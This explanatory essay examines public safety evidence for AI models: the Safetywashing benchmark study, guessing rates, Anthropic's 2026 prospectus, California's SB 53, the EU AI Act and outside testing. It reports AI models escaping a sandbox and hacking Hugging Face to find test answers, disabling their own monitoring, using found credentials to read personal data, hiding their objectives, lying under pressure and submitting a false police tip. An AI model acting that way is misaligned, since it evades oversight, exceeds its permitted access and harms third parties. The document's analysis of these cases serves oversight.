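Rolfes argues in a note that Anthropic has a moat, an advantage that competitors find hard to copy. The first evidence is SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Rolfes cites press coverage of Anthropic's launch for one score and OpenAI's launch post for the other. Rolfes also calls the test the one "most correlated with real-world coding performance" but gives no source for the correlation.

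Rolfes also argues that Anthropic's real moat is Claude Code, its programming product, because companies build it into their work and find it costly to replace. Rolfes gives benchmark leads a "half-life" of six to 12 months. The estimates of Anthropic's value depend on revenue and profit margins, so the test scores are supporting evidence that customers have a reason to stay.

That is a sensible use of a capability metric, but none of the assessment's five dimensions covers safety. "Governance optionality" concerns Anthropic's legal form and who controls its shares, and the events that would change PitchBook's view involve margins, revenue, profitability and share structure. Safety can affect all of these, as GM's shareholders learned when Cruise lost its permit. High capability can also be a commercial risk. According to paddo, Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after an export ban.

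### Why capability does not settle safety

Companies publish safety benchmarks too, but some of these mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this is. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

Researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best separated strong models from weak ones. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.

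The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two orders with Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the orders are identical and −100% if they are reversed. They treated anything under 40% as low. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%.

| Benchmark | What a higher score should mean | Correlation with capability |
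|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | Expresses as much confidence as its accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
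| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mainly tracked capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. On several others, more capable models did worse because they flattered users more or contained more information that could help someone build a weapon.

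The choice of formula alone can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. In a simple case with accuracy *a* and constant confidence *c*, the score is

(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time but assigns 80% confidence to its answers scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. One that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second model is perfectly calibrated, yet it gets the worse (higher) score because it is right less often. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy.

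A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful. Wrong answers can hurt people, so users benefit if a more capable model makes fewer mistakes. The study argues only that such gains come from general progress and that a company should not present them as separate safety work. Its sample is small and now old. With 26 models, the 95% range for the jailbreak correlation is roughly −63% to +9%, so the true correlation could be zero.

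*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, measures honesty separately from knowledge. The researchers first asked a model neutral questions to establish what it normally states as fact, then pressured it to contradict those answers. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models often lied under pressure.

Anthropic's own results also include safety findings that nobody could have predicted from a capability score. On the scientific research test, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% against 29.0% for Opus 5. In its September 2026 system card (a developer's own report on a model's tests and risks), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 in an automated audit and cooperated somewhat more readily with misuse. However, it was less likely to claim falsely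 that it had finished a task.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis also measures how often models answer factual questions wrongly instead of declining to answer. Its AA-Omniscience test calculates this rate as a share of the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The firm published the figures below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

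| Model | Effort setting | Wrong guesses as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

These are all leading models, and Carbon had just ranked first on the firm's overall index. A buyer who compared them only by rank would miss a fivefold difference in how often they guess.

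The figure is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly and has a guessing rate *h*, it gives wrong answers to a fraction (1 − *a*)*h* of all questions. With a guessing rate of 50%, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly gets 20% wrong, while one that answers 90% correctly gets 5% wrong. A model that knows more can therefore make fewer errors than one that knows less, even if its guessing rate is higher.

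The guessing rate is closer to safety evidence than an exam score, because a confident wrong answer can mislead a doctor or programmer. It still doesn't measure harm, which depends on what people ask and whether they check the answer.

### What benchmarks are good for

Other people can rerun benchmarks, which is an important advantage over most of the company figures for self-driving cars. Epoch found the problem with o3's score within days of the release because it had the test and could use the model. Researchers who doubted Tesla's crash statistics had only Tesla's totals to work from. Standard tests also let people follow progress over several years, as with FrontierMath.

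Some launch scores are harder to repeat than others. In one test of Mythos Preview's ability to handle long texts, half the problems were too long for the version that customers could use. Other tests are expensive to run or use private questions that only the test's owner holds. Keeping questions private prevents models from learning the answers in advance, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

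Capability scores can also be safety evidence when the capability is dangerous. Anthropic tests its models on chemistry and biology to judge whether they could help someone make a weapon, and a high score is a reason for stronger safeguards. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Testing with maximum effort, repeated attempts and no safeguards can make a launch score misleading for customers, but it is right for a danger test because the company needs to know the most a model can do.

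## Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its initial public offering in November 2026. Buyers can sue over material falsehoods in the prospectus, so readers have good reason to trust it on revenue, debts, voting rights and past incidents. They can learn much less from it about how often Anthropic's models cause harm, because the law protects people who buy the shares and officials do not test the product.

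### From draft to listing

A US company that wants to sell shares registers them with the SEC on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus. It can first submit a draft confidentially and respond to the SEC staff's questions before making it public. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft, without setting a price or number of shares.

The first public version of Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on October 26 and left the number of shares and the price range blank. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

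The SEC declared the registration effective the next day, and the offering grew to 980 million shares at $83. That raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. By the closing on November 20, the public had paid about $93.5 billion, and seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had paid another $26.0 billion for non-voting shares in a private sale, according to Anthropic (2026).

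Constantin (2026) reported an opening price of $111.50 in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The warnings evidently did not deter many investors, but the price doesn't show whether they disbelieved the warnings or thought the likely profit was worth the risk.

### What Anthropic told investors

The risk factors section of Anthropic's prospectus, which describes what could harm the value of the investment, runs to 69,800 words. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) includes a chart comparing this section across technology companies' filings. The next longest has 50,400 words, and Meta's has 15,600. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) gives the length of the whole filing as about 240,000 words, so risk factors make up about 29% of it.

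The length of a prospectus's risk section is a poor measure of candour. Companies going public commonly give a long list of risks, as Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Whether a statement comes with a number, a method or an outside source matters more. The table sorts some of the main statements as reporters quoted or described them.

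| Kind of statement | What Anthropic told investors | Number | Method | Outside source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | Its models write "a large and growing share" of its code | None | None | None |
| Capability claim | Its best models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons | None | None | None |
| Safety claim | It has safeguards against misuse, but they are incomplete | None | None | None |
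| Incident | Four of its models got into other organisations' systems without permission | Four models | Found during cybersecurity tests | None |
| Incident | AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail | None | None | None |
| Risk factor | Advanced AI could threaten humanity | None | None | Unnamed researchers, regulators and others |
| Risk factor | It has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing | $750 billion | Total of its commitments | Suppliers know their own contracts |

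The most precise figures measure the business. Anthropic's website for the offering lists third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than 12 times that of a year earlier, and over 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 in the previous 12 months. Like Waymo's weekly rides, these figures measure usage, and they show that companies find Claude worth paying for.

The statement about weapons is both a capability claim and a warning. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to someone making such weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). This is a frank admission about existing products. But "meaningful" could mean saving an expert an afternoon or enabling a novice to do something they otherwise couldn't, and readers would need the test results to know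 which. The admission may not hurt sales. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, observed that AI's enormous risk, together with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

The main safety claim is so heavily qualified that it guarantees almost nothing. Anthropic has safeguards to detect and block misuse, but they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It would help to know how many misuse attempts the safeguards stop and how many get through.

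### The incidents

The incidents are the closest thing in the prospectus to safety evidence. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to a real system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read an individual's personal information, according to Mills. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

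That finding is reassuring about the models' motives, if one accepts it, but it makes no difference to the person whose data the model read. It also comes from Anthropic's own investigation. The figure of four models is hard to interpret without the number of tests Anthropic ran. Four models breaking out in ten tests would be alarming, but the rate might be tiny if there were a million.

People outside Anthropic sometimes report incidents too. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation on July 18, 2026, according to ABC News. The police received the tip themselves, so they did not need Anthropic to tell them about it, but outsiders cannot directly observe most of what happens in the company's internal tests.

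Anthropic also warned that its own safety evidence could become less reliable. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The models also increasingly do the company's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend, could damage the work meant to detect the problem. This may be the most useful warning in the document for anyone who relies on Anthropic's safety reports.

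### Who pays if the prospectus is wrong

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of registered shares sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect. Anthropic's took effect on November 18. Unlike shareholders suing under Rule 10b-5, these buyers don't have to prove intent or recklessness, and they usually don't have to show that they relied on the statement. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

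Because the banks need that defence, their lawyers question managers and ask for documents before the sale, which provides a limited outside check. But the banks earn fees when the shares sell, and securities law does not require them to test a model.

Section 11 also covers some omissions that Rule 10b-5 does not. Buyers can sue if the company left out a material fact that SEC rules required it to disclose. Those rules require a company to describe the material risks of investing in it, but they do not specifically require it to report how often an AI model causes harm. The company can therefore omit that rate unless the omission makes something else in the prospectus misleading.

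The damages depend on the share price. If a buyer paid *p* for a share that cost $83 in the offering, and it was worth *v* when the suit began, the most the buyer can claim is

min(*p*, 83) − *v*

Someone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 and still held the share when it was worth $60 would have lost $51.50 but could claim at most $23. Defendants can reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had causes other than errors in the prospectus. If the shares were still worth more than $83, buyers would have no claim under Section 11 even if the prospectus was badly wrong. The seven partners have no Section 11 claim over their private purchase because those shares were not registered.

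Liability under Section 11 could in theory reach the whole $93.5 billion, but it is only loosely connected to safety. An accident that injured many people without moving the share price would cost Anthropic nothing under Section 11, although the victims could sue under other laws. The kind of catastrophe that the risk factors describe might leave no court able to hear a claim.

### Why the warnings are so long

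The safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic's predictions about AI lack a protection that Tesla's forecasts on an earnings call can have. But under a separate doctrine developed by courts, specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. Courts also give some protection to opinions, such as Anthropic's belief that AI will change the economy more than industrialisation did.

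A company in this position has strong reasons to list a risk and almost none to leave one out, since investors rarely sue because a prospectus was too gloomy. Anthropic's warnings may still be sincere, as its leaders were saying similar things years before the offering. But the length of the risk section is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about lawsuits would also write a long one.

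The law gives stronger support to the incident reports. Describing a danger as a possibility can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let Facebook's shareholders proceed with a Rule 10b-5 suit partly because the company had presented misuse of users' data as something that could occur when it already had. That is a good reason to write that safeguards "have been" circumvented, and not only that they may be.

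Another rule discourages companies from citing outside testers. A company that quotes a report in its registration statement as an expert's report generally needs the expert's written consent, and the expert can become liable under Section 11 for that part of the statement. Auditors accept this risk and charge for it, but a small non-profit that evaluates AI models might well refuse consent.

### What the SEC checks

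The SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, according to its cover. Anyone who claims otherwise commits a criminal offence. Every US prospectus has such a notice, so it is not evidence about Anthropic in particular.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* notes that SEC staff review a filing and can comment on a company's disclosures. They look for missing information, unclear wording and unsupported claims, and the company answers by letter or amends the filing. In principle, they could ask Anthropic for the evidence behind a statement about its safeguards, but they do not run the model to see whether the safeguards work. The Dutch vehicle authority, by contrast, sent its own staff out in Tesla's cars before approving them.

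The SEC's comment letters will show whether its staff asked Anthropic about safety. The SEC normally publishes these letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

### Candid compared with what?

Mills called the filing an "unusually candid warning" and wrote that no other company in modern history had gone to such extremes. Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, credited the law, telling Ortutay that one of the great things about US markets is that companies must clearly explain such risks to people before taking their money.

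Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same text and concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot". In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. He noted that the text mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", then lists regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. Anthropic thus reports that people worry about a catastrophe without saying how likely it thinks one is. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much more direct, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

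Both readings are reasonable. The filing is extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses, but cautious compared with what Anthropic's leaders say in public. A lawyer could defend the wording, since it is certainly true that people have raised concerns, whereas a probability would invite questions about its basis. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic even warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Still, an investor who read only the prospectus would be less worried than one who had listened to Amodei.

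Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everyone else. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" on harm to third parties, covering matters such as who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

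His description of the prospectus is correct, but a prospectus is supposed to cover risks to investors, so the fault lies more with the disclosure rules than with Anthropic's filing. Some of his examples also have little to do with the company. They include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people before Anthropic had released a model, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content.

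Chakravorti's argument is stronger on Anthropic's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires it to report periodically to shareholders on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results, and by default the law does not require an outsider to verify them. He argues that it is reasonable to expect such a company to publish more.

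### Does the prospectus commit Anthropic to anything?

A prospectus describes a company's position on one date. If Anthropic truthfully described a safety policy on November 18 and dropped it in January, Section 11 would give buyers no claim over the change.

Mowshowitz found few firm promises to begin with. In September, Amodei wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also promised independent evaluators permanent access inside Anthropic, on the same terms as employees. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will keep the promise about evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

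The business plan makes a unilateral slowdown even less likely. According to Mowshowitz, its core is "closing the loop", in which AI models do the work of building better ones, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Anthropic also warns that the models' contribution to its research could carry AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted by Ortutay). It deserves credit for telling investors both that the plan is necessary for the business and that it could outpace the company's safety work, but disclosure does not resolve the conflict.

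The voting rules are more binding. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Outsiders can check these rules against the company's charter and see who could decide to delay a dangerous model, though the rules don't specify when Anthropic must do so.

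### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX, which owns Grok developer xAI, published a prospectus in May 2026. By Ortutay's count, SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's prospectus. The difference is hard to interpret because a shorter risk section could mean fewer dangers or less disclosure, and SpaceX also has to cover its rocket and satellite businesses.

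The AI risks SpaceX disclosed were mostly ones that authorities were already looking into. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported in April that SpaceX had warned it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company's description of Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which produce less restrained output. SpaceX also listed AI laws in the European Union, California and New York as risks, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

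*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that by December SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints that Grok had created sexualised images. Accounting rules generally require a company to record such a loss once it is probable and the company can estimate it. The sum covers expected legal costs, including those from other disputes, and does not show how many people the images harmed.

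SpaceX makes a weaker capability claim, calling Grok "among the fastest-advancing frontier models relative to peers", as quoted in *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). The phrase specifies no test, and a model can advance quickly because it started far behind. SpaceX also disclosed inquiries by the Irish data-protection authority and the US Federal Trade Commission, according to the same article. The FTC inquiry looked at how AI companies had evaluated the safety of their chatbots. Readers can look for the agencies' findings later, which makes these disclosures easier to follow up than Anthropic's account of its own tests.

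Investors complained about SpaceX's filing too. SOC Investment Group wrote a letter about what it considered omissions concerning xAI, including whether SpaceX should have tested xAI's assets for a fall in value. Shareholders mainly use a prospectus to answer financial questions like this one.

### OpenAI's absence

OpenAI has not published a prospectus because it has not offered shares to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an offering in 2026 and told Fortune in September that "given everything happening with safety", this would be an "ill-advised moment". He added that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

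That is a serious argument, since public shareholders might press a company to release models sooner. But safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Ma notes that OpenAI was already leaning towards one in June, when a top consideration was SpaceX's offering, after which SpaceX's shares had jumped and then fallen sharply. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready to go public in 2027.

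The delay also postpones the disclosures that an offering would require. OpenAI can still report incidents when it chooses. According to ABC News, it had disclosed by late October that some of its AI agents had disabled their own monitoring. But it has no registration statement for investors to sue over under Section 11. Kitson reports that OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion from private investors, who can ask for confidential information before investing. US securities law does not require OpenAI to give the public that information.

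## Safety disclosure laws and outside testing of AI models

California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to disclose safety information even if they never sell shares to the public. Developers still write most of this information themselves, and officials keep some of the most useful parts confidential. California's law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone, even the state, when its models escaped from a test and hacked another company in July 2026. Outside testers are more independent, but they mostly need the developer's permission to test a model.

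### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The most demanding requirements apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

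The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping an attacker with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't count a fall in the share price as property damage, although shareholders usually need such a fall to sue.

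A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, and then follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The summary must state how much outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none could comply by saying so.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. A California Assembly committee chose that date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Later amendments dropped the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

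SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone traded shares or lost money. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim could still break the law. A developer that fails to follow its framework can't use the exemption, because it covers only statements.

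One drawback is that executives may say less about catastrophic risk, because silence is safer than a remark that later looks misleading. Large developers must still publish a framework and risk summaries, which sets a minimum for what they disclose.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that made a false statement would break the law without facing this penalty.

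### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off their safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an environment whose only connection to the internet was a service that fetched software. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

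SB 53 requires developers to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

| Kind of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far too small |
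| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Control was lost, but there was no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law's exclusion covers only deception in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion did not apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Someone would still have had to show that the models had deceived OpenAI rather than simply broken out. The state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

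The deadline also depends on the developer noticing the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

A report to the state wouldn't have informed the public anyway, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without company names. The public learned about this attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to announce it.

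In August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before, according to Fortune (2026).

### Enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this level required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

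OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test of whether a model could work this way, and relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgment.

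A company may be reading its own rule correctly, but a clarification published on release day is weak evidence of what the rule meant before. SB 53 also lets developers write their own commitments and weaken them later if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels.

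The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint, and no penalty under SB 53 has been reported. The office investigated the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair-competition law can also cover breaches of other statutes.

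California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, closely watched environments when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both counts use the same definition, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. The number of tests is still missing, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often it loses control of agents.

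The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI up to $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer who received a misleading assurance. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

### What the EU requires

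The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply with the Act.

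| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Incident reports, technical documents on request and, under the code, a risk report on each model |
| What the public sees | The safety framework and a risk summary for each model | A summary of the training data and, under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk |
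| Outside testing | The company must disclose how far it used any | The code generally expects it, with exceptions |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. California's attorney general can investigate a developer, but SB 53 gives no state agency a comparable power to test models.

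The code also has a lower threshold for reporting incidents. It asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, even if no one was hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be more likely to qualify, although it is less clear how the rules apply to an experimental model not yet on the European market.

European officials get more evidence than Californian officials, but the European public doesn't necessarily see more. Californians have a right to a summary of a model's risk assessment results, while what Europeans can see depends largely on what the company and the AI Office consider necessary.

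### System cards as evidence

Most of what the public knows about a model's safety comes from the developer's system card, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, signs of deception and other unwanted behaviour, and the model's safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, describes how customers can restrict which websites the model visits.

The cards are much better safety evidence than a launch score. Developers sometimes include unflattering results, such as Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than an earlier model. But they also decide what to test and what to leave out, and readers usually can't repeat the tests on the same version of the model.

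Before 2026 a developer could also publish a model card late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its card about three weeks later. The six-page card did not mention Google's framework for dangerous capabilities. Google had promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to report publicly on how it tested its models, and a group of British members of parliament later accused it of breaking that promise.

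SB 53 now bans this kind of delay for models above its computing threshold. But the law doesn't count a model as released if the developer shares it mainly for development or evaluation. A company might argue that this exception covers a public "experimental" version, though the argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 items. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed many of the items and some of the companies between editions, so the drop isn't an exact measure of how much disclosure declined.

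In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic received three points on the first 18 items, which concern training data. It earned one of them for naming its web crawler and describing how websites can opt out. It received none for the amount of training data, which it called proprietary.

The index measures openness, not safety. For example, a company can earn the point for data workers' pay and conditions by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. That is a reasonable way to score honesty, but a high total doesn't mean that a model is safe, and a low total can result from commercial secrecy that has little to do with harm.

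Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but that their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks is patchy. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test, so developers can comply with it and still publish safety results that nobody can compare.

### Who lets outside testers in

Developers usually decide whether outsiders can test a model, and sometimes what the testers can publish.

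| Tester | Who grants access | Who pays for the testing | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a US non-profit | The developer | Mainly donors, and METR takes no payment from developers for evaluations | Varies by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer, by agreement | The UK government | Full terms not public |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The developer, by agreement | The US government | Full terms not public |

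METR's terms have varied by model. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before the model's release in August 2025, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. In November 2026 Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of findings on Mythos 5.2.

A company's right to review a tester's report is reasonable if it covers only trade secrets and details that could help attackers. If the company must approve the whole text, a tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften the wording, even if the company never withholds approval.

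The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Governments can also offer testers resources that a non-profit usually can't, such as classified knowledge about weapons. But a government that depends on a company's goodwill for access has some of the same reasons as a non-profit to avoid offending it.

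### What one test found and could not examine

In April 2026 the UK institute published its evaluation of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could hack. The model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

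Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do it, but not how reliably, because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

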